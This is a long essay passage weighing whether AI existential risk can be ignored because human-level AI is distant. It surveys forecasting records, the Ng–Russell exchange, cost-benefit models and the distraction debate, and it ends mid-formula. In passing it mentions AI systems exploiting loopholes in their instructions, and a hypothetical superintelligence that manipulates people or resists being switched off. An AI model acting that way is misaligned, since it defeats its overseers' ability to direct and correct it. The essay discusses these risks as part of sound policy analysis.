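Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from the 1950s onwards. Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. Forecasters most often said AI was 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they made the prediction. A forecast in that range implies that the forecaster's work will soon matter, but the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check it.

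The paper became well known for another result, later found to be mistaken, that the predictions of experts looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala had read a column of their own spreadsheet as recording who was an expert, when it recorded how each person had reached a prediction. Several people, including Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, had appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction. When Armstrong sorted the data again, the groups differed: 54 percent of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers. He still saw a tendency to choose that range in every group except the miscellaneous one.

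Armstrong and Sotala distrust the forecasts mainly because people who predict human-level AI get no feedback, a reason that does not depend on the spreadsheet. Psychologists who study expertise find that people develop good judgement when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do the next day. Nobody has ever watched human-level AI arrive, so a researcher can predict it for an entire career without once being corrected. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are much better at estimating how long hard work will take than when a new idea will come. They point out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859.

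This record, which sceptics have often used against people who say that AI is near, counts just as heavily against people who are sure that it is far off, because someone who predicts 2100 gets no feedback either. The record also makes early forecasts look worse than late ones, because no forecast can be shown to be too late until human-level AI exists. All fifteen predictions in the database that had already failed had named dates that were too early. A later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), calls for greater uncertainty in predictions of every type.

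### The forecasts that have come due

Forecasters now get feedback on smaller questions, such as how well AI will do on a particular test by the end of the year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared such forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who predicted the slowest progress. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

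Todd scores his own forecasts too. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. His forecast was more optimistic than most, but AI had reached 94 percent by September 2026.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. They expected it to take 17 years to be able to install the wiring in a new house, a job electricians still do. In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast for solving such a mathematics problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

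Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. However, these forecasters had unusually short timelines, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

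This is the best evidence available about who can forecast AI, and it favours people with shorter timelines. But it covers only a year or two, and mainly tasks that a computer can mark. Someone could predict next year's test scores well and still be badly wrong about how far those scores are from human-level AI.

### The spread in late 2026

Ord cites an essay by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines usually expected AGI in ten to twenty years, and argued that preparation should start soon because it could take that long. People with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would come within thirty years, or perhaps even this century. Many people with long timelines now expect it in ten to twenty years. For example, Ege Erdil, whose doubts about an intelligence explosion appear above, gives a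 median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, which would have counted as fairly early a decade ago. The average forecast on Metaculus fell from about fifty years to about five within a five-year period.

People at the leading companies give much earlier dates. In September 2026, Google DeepMind set up an institute to study the consequences of AGI, which it said was close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). That is only a few years later than the mid-2020s date his co-founder Shane Legg gave more than a decade ago. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests testing for it by asking whether a system that knew only what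 people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, a test most humans would fail.

Company leaders' forecasts deserve attention because they see models that the public does not, but also some skepticism because they have to raise a great deal of money. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is wrong by as much as company leaders' shorter-term forecasts have been, the actual time could be as long as nine years. Nobody knows whether the same correction works over this longer period.

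Independent panels expect a longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and superforecasters, conducted in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

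The same panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert between three and four hours. An Anthropic model passed three hours by that measure on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Ord argues that when well-informed people disagree this much, each of them should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than pick one of these views. He forecasts when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives a 10 percent chance that it will take more than 25 years.

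Ord's argument is a good reason not to be certain about the date, but a weaker reason to accept any particular range, because people can disagree widely when some of them haven't kept up with the evidence. The forecasts whose dates have passed give some reason to put more weight on the people who got them right.

### How likely a long wait still is

The first premise of the argument from distance is that dangerous AI is decades or more away. This is easier to assess with a definite period, such as thirty years. The forecasts above don't give a figure for that period directly, but they allow rough estimates. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts think the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, they give AGI a little under a 50 percent chance by the end of 2056, and slightly more than 50 percent to a later date or no AGI this century. A smooth curve through Ord's three figures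 puts about 30 percent beyond thirty years, and Kokotajlo's forecast puts at most 10 percent there.

The panel's figure is probably too high. Its question required a commercial product, a limit on cost and the agreement of most panelists, and any of these conditions could be met years after the first system with the necessary abilities. The panelists also answered before AI's mathematical results of September and October 2026, and until then experts and superforecasters had mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. Kokotajlo's figure may be too low if the physical world and the vaguer parts of ordinary jobs slow AI down as much as Erdil expects. A reasonable reader might put the chance that human-level AI is more than thirty years away at between 10 and 40 percent, and a figure near 25 percent is easy to defend. That chance is far too large to ignore, but someone who states flatly that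 such AI is more than thirty years away is now probably wrong.

The danger could come before or after human-level AI. A hostile system might still depend on people for chips and electricity for many years, which could delay the danger. But a comment on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey argues that AI could kill everyone before it reached either of the survey's milestones, since it would not need to be better than people at every job. These possibilities widen the range of plausible dates but don't clearly make the middle of that range earlier or later.

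A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, but many people still read a late median as a promise that nothing will happen before then. Ord's median is twelve years away, but he gives a chance of about one in five that transformative AI will arrive within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median is 2050, imply about the same chance by 2039. AI researchers' combined forecast in 2023 had a median of 2116 for full automation of labour, but still gave it a 10 percent chance by 2037.

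## Whether a danger can be set aside because it is distant

There is perhaps one chance in four that human-level AI is still more than thirty years away. Anyone who expects it to take that long and wants to ignore the danger until then must also assume that such a distant danger needs no attention now. This is the second premise of the argument from distance. People defend it by claiming that nobody can do anything useful yet, that the danger is too improbable to count, or that attention is scarce and present harms need it more. Only the first of these claims depends on distance, since a near danger can also be improbable and attention would be just as scarce if human-level AI were due next year.

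### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known defence of the claim about usefulness is a remark Andrew Ng made in 2015, when he worked for the Chinese search company Baidu. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* gives it in full. Ng said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, he said, people may have colonised Mars and may be dying there of pollution, and someone might ask how he could fail to care about them. His answer was that "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively.

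*Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* gives the short version of Ng's argument, which is just that nobody has landed on Mars yet. The long version is better. In it, Ng claims only that nobody in 2015 could have done anything about the deaths on Mars, without treating those deaths as unimportant.

His estimate of the distance looks weaker now than when he made it. He thought AI was so basic partly because translation programs had read far more than any person could and still translated much worse, but translation is no longer a good example. He also wrote that everyone in the field was hoping for a breakthrough and that nobody could predict when one would come. If nobody could predict it, he had little basis for estimating "hundreds of years".

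The comparison has another weakness, even if he were right about the date. Crowding on Mars would build up over generations, so the colonists could track their numbers, and they would know from experience on Earth how to respond. But a loss of control over AI might happen quickly, and the system might resist correction, so people could not rely on fixing the problem after they noticed it.

Stuart Russell answered Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article from October 2019. He argues that the right time to worry depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. He writes that if astronomers discovered that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069, governments would launch an emergency project at once, because nobody could say in advance how much time it would need.

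Early work is much easier to justify for an asteroid than for AI. With enough observations, astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and predict the date of impact with near certainty. Nobody can give such a date for AI. Engineers also know roughly what to do, which is to change the asteroid's speed a little, and the physics will be the same in 2069. Russell's example therefore shows that fifty years of distance isn't enough by itself to excuse inaction. It is a much weaker reply to Ng, who said that he didn't know what to work on. The lack of a date is also a problem for people who would rather wait, because nobody can plan to start ten years before an event whose date is unknown. Models of when to begin are meant to address this problem.

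Russell also revises Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars. He points out that nobody was trying to crowd billions of people onto Mars, while companies and governments were already putting huge resources into more capable AI, with very little thought about what would happen if they succeeded. He thinks their pursuit of AI is more like planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

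This is closer to the real situation, but anyone planning a Mars mission knows that people need air and how to supply it. The planners also have every reason to solve that problem first, because the mission fails at once without air. An AI company can sell useful products for years without knowing how to control a much more capable system, so the incentives in AI are worse than those in Russell's example. However, "very little thought" is less accurate than it was in 2019, since AI companies now employ safety researchers such as Evan Hubinger. In a fairer version today, the mission would have a life-support team, with no assurance that the team would finish before the launch.

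Neither man's comparison can settle whether early work on AI is useful, so it is better to look at the work itself. In their 2014 survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy thought researchers could already pursue several promising directions. They agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that early research might show whole classes of AI design to be unsafe, and that it was best to find this out before anyone invested heavily in them. Companies have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into one class of design, so part of that opportunity has gone. But the survey also offers some support for Ng's view, because early researchers have to guess what kind of AI will be built, and some will guess wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered machines with human-like architectures one of the most promising long-term approaches, and the leading companies built something else.

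Researchers now have to guess less because they can run experiments on systems that people use every day. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio writes that researchers have already found signs of the behaviour that worries them, such as systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions. Andrew Ng's statement that he didn't know how to work productively on the problem was reasonable in 2015, but as a claim about technical research it is now out of date.

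Bengio notes that legislation, regulatory bodies and treaties take years, and sometimes decades, to set up, while the date of AGI is unknown. By contrast, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that planning is impractical because the unknowns grow exponentially as one forecasts further ahead. This is right about detailed rules, since a law written in 2015 to govern AGI would probably have described the wrong kind of machine. The objection has less force against general preparations, such as an agency with competent staff and the power to inspect laboratories, because these would be useful whatever the machines turned out to be like.

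Richards and colleagues also expect plenty of warning, because each step towards mines, factories and power stations that run without human workers would be a "checkpoint" where people could stop. In a philosophical analysis, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) are unconvinced by checkpoints after a superintelligence exists, since it might manipulate markets or people to get what it needed. They are more hopeful about earlier checkpoints, but note that people disagree about what those are.

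But people can stop at a checkpoint only if they recognise it and somebody has the authority to call a halt. People can usefully work out what the signs would be, and who would act on them, before the factories are automatic. The argument from checkpoints therefore supports preparing now, although its supporters use it to justify waiting.

### Small chances of enormous losses

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a person who completely ignores the risk from AGI seems to need a confident belief in at least one of four propositions:

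1. AGI is very remote.
2. AGI would pose no major risk even if people created it.
3. Very little effective work is possible at this stage.
4. It would not matter if AGI destroyed humanity.

To set the danger aside, a person must be confident that AGI is remote. Someone who only suspects this still thinks AGI might be near, and so has some reason to want the danger studied. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected the first proposition because experts disagreed so widely that nobody was entitled to be sure whether AGI was near. The case against it is stronger today, because even forecasters with long timelines leave a substantial chance of AGI within thirty years. The second proposition is still open to argument, but few of the sceptics who doubt that AI would kill everyone claim to be certain that it would do no lasting damage. Some writers have defended the fourth. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis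 suggested that the fate of one planet is irrelevant in a galaxy with hundreds of billions of stars, and that more intelligent machines might as well replace us, but hardly anyone who dismisses the danger as distant would want to rely on that argument.

The list has two gaps. Several moderate doubts can together produce a very low probability, even if none is a confident belief, because the chances multiply. A person could also reject all four propositions and still do nothing because the available remedies cost too much. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention high cost elsewhere in their survey as a possible reason for inaction, but they leave it off the list.

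Asteroid impacts are a useful comparison for judging how low the probability would have to be. Most people consider them worth studying, although even the higher estimates put the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact below 0.1 percent per century. Someone who gave AGI a 3 percent chance of arriving this century, and a 3 percent chance of destroying humanity if it did, would put the danger at 0.09 percent, about the same as the asteroid risk. Anyone who thinks AI is less worth studying than asteroids therefore has to be extremely confident that AGI will not arrive this century, or that it would not destroy humanity if it did.

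Richards and colleagues use asteroids to argue for the opposite conclusion. They point out that an asteroid strike is a known existential risk, but people spend relatively little time and money on preventing one because it is improbable and other problems are more pressing. Both uses of the example are correct, since governments pay for some work on asteroids but don't make it one of the world's highest priorities. The example supports studying an improbable danger, but not reorganising the economy around it. Richards and colleagues accept this, since they say that research on existential risk from AI should continue and object only to ranking that risk alongside nuclear war and pandemics.

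The more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A hospital follows this principle when it tests many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary test. The philosopher Huw Price thinks that people overlook the principle because it has no catchy name, and *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) proposes its title as a slogan.

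Price's main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that the rockets' rubber seals could fail in cold weather. The day before the launch, they argued for hours for a delay, but the company's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA officials. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers the physicist Richard Feynman consulted afterwards put the risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price takes commercial flying as a rough standard. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in ten million flights. He suggests that an acceptable risk to the whole species should be no higher than that.

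*Challenger* is an unusually favourable example for him, as he partly admits. The engineers had designed the part that failed, they knew how cold it would be, and they could say what would go wrong. People who warn about superintelligence have nothing so specific. The slogan is also only a reason to examine a danger before dismissing it; it isn't a guide to how much to spend on it. One in ten million is a standard for how much risk to run, and someone could accept it without thinking that any particular safety project was worth the money.

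A natural objection is that the principle would justify almost anything. In the thought experiment philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little you believe him, he can name a reward big enough to make the bargain look worthwhile. Richards and colleagues make a similar complaint about Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because wrongly disbelieving would bring an infinite loss. If extinction is an infinite loss, any chance of it matters more than everything else, and they ask why those who believe this don't propose to bomb data centres.

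This would be a serious problem for an argument that relied on an infinite loss or a minute probability, but the case for attention to AI relies on neither. Bengio points to a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. The answers to such surveys depend a good deal on the wording, so the exact figure is unreliable. But even if it were a hundred times too high, the chance would still be 0.05 percent, about half the higher asteroid estimate for a century. With eight billion people alive, that would be an expected loss of four million lives, which is enough to justify a good deal of research but far from enough to justify every possible measure.

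The objection works better against people who base their case on the future generations that extinction would prevent. Longtermism is the view that the long-run future matters enormously, largely because so many people might live in it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, concede that one prominent longtermist argument goes too far, because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if doing so requires extreme sacrifices from the people alive today. They conclude that democratic governments can't use this argument to set policy.

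In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the stakes are astronomical at all. The paper starts from a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20 percent per century, a figure that many people worried about extinction would accept, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the future is worth nearly a thousand.

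Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*, and survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and everything expected after it. The gain is therefore *fv*, which does not depend on the level of risk. A high risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also means that humanity, if it survives this century, will probably die out soon afterwards. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only the value of one more century.

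Thorstad tests several assumptions that might keep the stakes astronomical. One is that the value of each century grows with the square of the time that has passed, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times the first. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth nearly 50,000 centuries if the risk is 0.2 percent, but less than five if it is 20 percent. The most promising assumption is that humanity is passing through a short "time of perils" and will soon be much safer. If the risk is 20 percent for two centuries and 0.1 percent ever after, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad sees little evidence that the period will be short, since people who think the present risk is high usually point to new technology, and there will be more of it.

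The mathematics is sound, and it is a problem for anyone who believes both that extinction is very likely in every century and that preventing it now is worth trillions of lives. But Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for instance by managing every other risk, because he considers the question too large for his paper. Many people who fear AI expect it either to destroy humanity or to make it much safer, and his argument is weakest against them.

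Thorstad's result also does not support the argument from distance. On the simple model, a project that reduced the risk from 20 percent to 18 percent would be worth roughly as much as everything of value in ten years of human life. Thorstad says that reducing the risk may well be valuable without being astronomically so.

### Counting only people now alive

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks what a society should spend if it cares only about people already alive. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's GDP by cutting back their activity. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person,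 more than the roughly $85,000 the economy produces per person in a year.

How much to spend also depends on whether the spending would work. In the simplest form of Jones's model, the share of income that goes to prevention, relative to the share that people consume, is the product of three numbers:

- the effectiveness of the spending, which he takes to be at least 0.01, meaning that spending 1 percent more reduces the risk by 0.01 percent of its level;
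- the size of the risk, for which he uses 1 percent;
- the value of a person's remaining life, which is about 180 times what that person consumes in a year.

The product is 0.018, so even these cautious figures support spending about 1.8 percent of GDP. When Jones runs the full model with many values for the uncertain quantities, it supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most cases, and more than 8 percent on average. It supports no spending mainly when the risk is low and the spending is ineffective.

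The figure for effectiveness is a guess. Nobody knows how much danger a billion dollars of safety research removes, and if it removes none, the product is zero whatever the other two numbers are. The model therefore can't refute Ng, who claimed that the work would be useless. But it does show that people can have reason to care about extinction without counting trillions of unborn people, as some philosophers do. Jones reports that Richard Posner used the same kind of reasoning about the value of life in 2004. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that governments would spend much more on preventing catastrophes if they followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Such analysis doesn't always favour caution, though. In earlier work on whether to develop AI at all, Jones found that if AI also lowered ordinary death rates, people might reasonably accept a fairly large risk of extinction to get it.

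In Jones's calculation, a more distant danger puts less value at stake. He assumes that the danger will arrive in about ten years, and never later than twenty. His typical American is 40 years old and has 40 years left to live. A catastrophe in ten years would take away only 30 of them, so he lowers the value at stake from $10 million to $7.5 million.

A danger thirty years away threatens ten years of that person's life, worth $2.5 million by the same rule, or about $1.85 million after Jones's discount of 1 percent a year. Avoiding a 1 percent risk would be worth $18,500, or about $600 a year for thirty years, which is still around 0.7 percent of GDP per person. This doesn't allow for the chance that the spending fails, and younger people have more to lose. A danger two hundred years away threatens nobody alive now.

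So the second premise is partly right, at least for people who care only about those already living. If Ng had been right that the danger was hundreds of years away, only concern for later generations would have given anyone a reason to act. A wait of thirty or forty years weakens the case for spending but does not remove it, and few informed forecasters now expect a much longer wait.

### Scarce attention

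Even a danger that deserves some attention may be a lower priority than others. Alfred Nordmann's and Daniel Dennett's objections to worrying about AGI both rest on this point. It is reasonable, since an ethics committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't use that time to discuss the software that decides who gets a loan. Ng made a stronger claim, that fears of killer AI were already leading policymakers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom" when they should have been thinking about lost jobs.

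Richards and colleagues explain most fully how the distraction would work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about. Rules designed for a future superintelligence may also interfere with rules for present systems. For example, restricting the publication of AI models might help keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it would also make models harder to scrutinize and could strengthen monopolies.

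The journal Nature made the argument famous in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which gives two main reasons. Talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) complains that the editorial dismisses the danger without engaging with it. The post also quotes the editorial's most practical demand, that government consultations should include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk.

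That demand is sensible, and a government could meet it without dropping any subject from the agenda. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, reply that the editorial seems to assume people can't worry about two things at once. Their reply is a little hasty, because a parliament with time for only one more bill this year can't pass two, even if its members worry about both dangers. Price later makes a better criticism, arguing that the editors had no body of expertise entitling them to dismiss the danger as "fearmongering", and that the consequences of being wrong should have made them more careful.

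Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into steps. It starts with four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating the policy debate, companies steering discussion towards future risks, and politicians preferring laws about future AI. The next step is that these effects, if they occur, distract people from the harms AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

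Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the evidence mostly doesn't support the distraction argument. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually did so by playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from a model's training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

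Their analysis shows that critics have claimed the distraction more often than they have demonstrated it. It is weaker evidence that no distraction occurred. Newsom signed laws about deepfakes, which proves that California could still pass them, but nobody knows how many more it would have passed if legislators had never debated the bill he vetoed. One of the co-authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a well-known open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper isn't from a neutral party.

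The best direct evidence is about ordinary people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers assigned some participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, or how great their impact would be. Only the third experiment asked everyone for all three ratings.

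The existential headlines worked as one would expect. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential headlines |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 |
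| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 (not significant after correction) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 (not significant after correction) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 (just short of significance after correction) |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 (not significant) |

The corrections are needed because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, and some results will look significant by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment fits the distraction argument, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. But the third experiment had no British participants, so it couldn't show whether the fall would recur in Britain. Participants in every group of that experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

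This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least for a few minutes. It is little evidence of how such reading affects budgets and laws. A participant could give every problem the top rating, but a finance minister has to divide a limited budget among them. The control group read nothing, so the comparison shows the effect of adding stories about extinction, whereas in a newspaper such a story may replace one about biased software. The participants were also members of the public, who don't award research grants or set a parliament's agenda.

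*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, interprets the experiments in much the same way, as evidence against the idea that talk of extinction simply distracts individuals. It leaves open the questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Settling the matter would require comparing what governments and funders did with what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, which is very hard to observe.

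Richards and colleagues also claim that a focus on existential risk can impair work on known harms, but not the reverse. This doesn't fit well with their main premise that attention is finite, since time spent on present harms is also unavailable for future ones. They are right that some work serves both purposes, such as research on detecting manipulation by AI systems. But checking recruitment software for bias won't reveal whether a much more capable system would let people switch it off. Bengio thinks people concerned with present harms and people concerned with existential risk should be allies, because both want governments to regulate AI companies, and opponents of regulation often have money at stake.

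Even if every part of the distraction argument were true, it would only justify giving the distant danger less time and money than present harms receive. To justify giving it none, the first hour or dollar spent on it would have to do less good than one more spent on something else. That is hard to believe of a subject that has had so little work, and Richards and colleagues don't believe it, since they want some of the research to continue. Their objection is stronger against large programmes. A few hundred researchers divert very little from other work, but 1 percent of American GDP is about $850 per person every year, and people who propose spending that much on AI risk should have to explain why it would do more good there than in hospitals or in preventing the next pandemic.

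## When to begin work on a danger whose date is unknown

Russell's advice to weigh the time left against the time needed to prepare is easy to follow when people know both. A council that must close an old bridge in twelve years, and needs eight to build a new one, can wait four years before starting. Nobody knows either figure for AI, but people can still estimate the chance that it will arrive before they are ready, and how much starting later would increase that chance.

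### A worked example

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives within 3 years and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 100, which is the range Ord gives. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, suits a wait that might be very long. The one that fits these two figures has a median of about 17 years, somewhat later than Ord's own median. The chance of arrival within *t* years is Φ((ln *t* − 2.85)/1.37), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

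Suppose also that preparation takes 15 years and is worthless until it is complete. If people start now, there is a 46 percent chance that AI will arrive before they finish. If they start in ten years, they will finish in year 25, and that chance rises to 61 percent. The table also covers a shorter and a longer preparation.

| Preparation takes | Too late if work starts now | Too late if work starts in ten years | Cost of the delay |
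|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 18% | 46% | 28 points |
| 15 years | 46% | 61% | 15 points |
| 40 years | 73% | 78% | 5 points |

In this case, delay does the most harm to the shortest projects, because a five-year project would probably succeed if it started now, while a forty-year project will probably be too late whenever it starts.

Suppose instead that AI can't arrive before year 50. A fifteen-year preparation would be complete by year 25 even after a ten-year delay, so the delay would do no harm. The case for starting now therefore depends on the chance that AI arrives early. Showing that the median date is 2050 rather than 2040 is not enough to show that the work can wait. That would require nearly ruling out arrival in the next few decades, which even forecasters with late medians don't do.

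Waiting until the date becomes clearer is unlikely to help. In his essay for Forethought, Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only the crudest responses will be possible. He also warns officials against simply choosing the plausible date they like best, which he compares to a mayor ignoring a 20 percent chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because experts say it might not.

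### Which work to do first

The worked example treats a year of preparation as equally useful whenever it happens. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives one reason to think later work is worth more and four reasons to think earlier work is.

The reason for working later is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another risk was greater, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. She wouldn't be to blame for failing to foresee this, but she could have chosen more useful work if she had waited.

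Course setting is better done early. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, it will train more of the wrong people every year until somebody notices. Self-improvement is also better done early, for the same reason that people usually take a degree at the start of a career. Organisations can improve themselves too, above all by making their own collapse less likely.

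Growth means using work now to produce more work later. Money invested at a few percent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can produce a much larger gain. Ord thinks an hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too fast may stray from its aims.

Serial depth also favours an early start, because some steps have to follow others. Even a large crew can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. If AI safety research is like this, a large budget in the final years can't replace an early start. Ord was least sure of this reason, since the business examples he knew suggested a lead of only a couple of years.

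He guessed that specific research in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much, a hundredfold difference for the same hour of work. He accepted that some early research was needed to find out whether the danger was credible, make the subject respectable and give a movement something to form around.

These guesses relied on dates from Müller and Bostrom's poll, which put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. A shorter wait leaves less time for growth to produce results, but Ord argues in a 2026 essay that the loss can be modest. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is only a one-in-five chance of transformative AI by then, so a book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have without time pressure. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five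 to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time.

### Extra weight for early arrival

Ord's first essay recommended leaving most direct research until later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that uncertainty about the date is a reason to do more of it now. Only people working today can do anything about a danger that arrives in five years, while many others will be able to work on one that arrives in fifty. If effort has diminishing returns, today's work is worth most in the futures where it makes up a large share of all the work done.

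His model compares an extra unit of work on two problems. In the first, *S*, human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and in the second, *L*, it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He assumes that nobody knows how hard either problem is, even to within a factor of several hundred. Doubling the effort from ten researcher-years to twenty then improves the chance of success about as much as doubling it from a thousand to two thousand. In mathematical terms, the chance rises with the logarithm of the total effort *r*, so one more unit adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*. Writing *p* for the probability of facing a problem, *n* for how relevant today's work will be to it, and *v* for the value of the extra unit, he gets:

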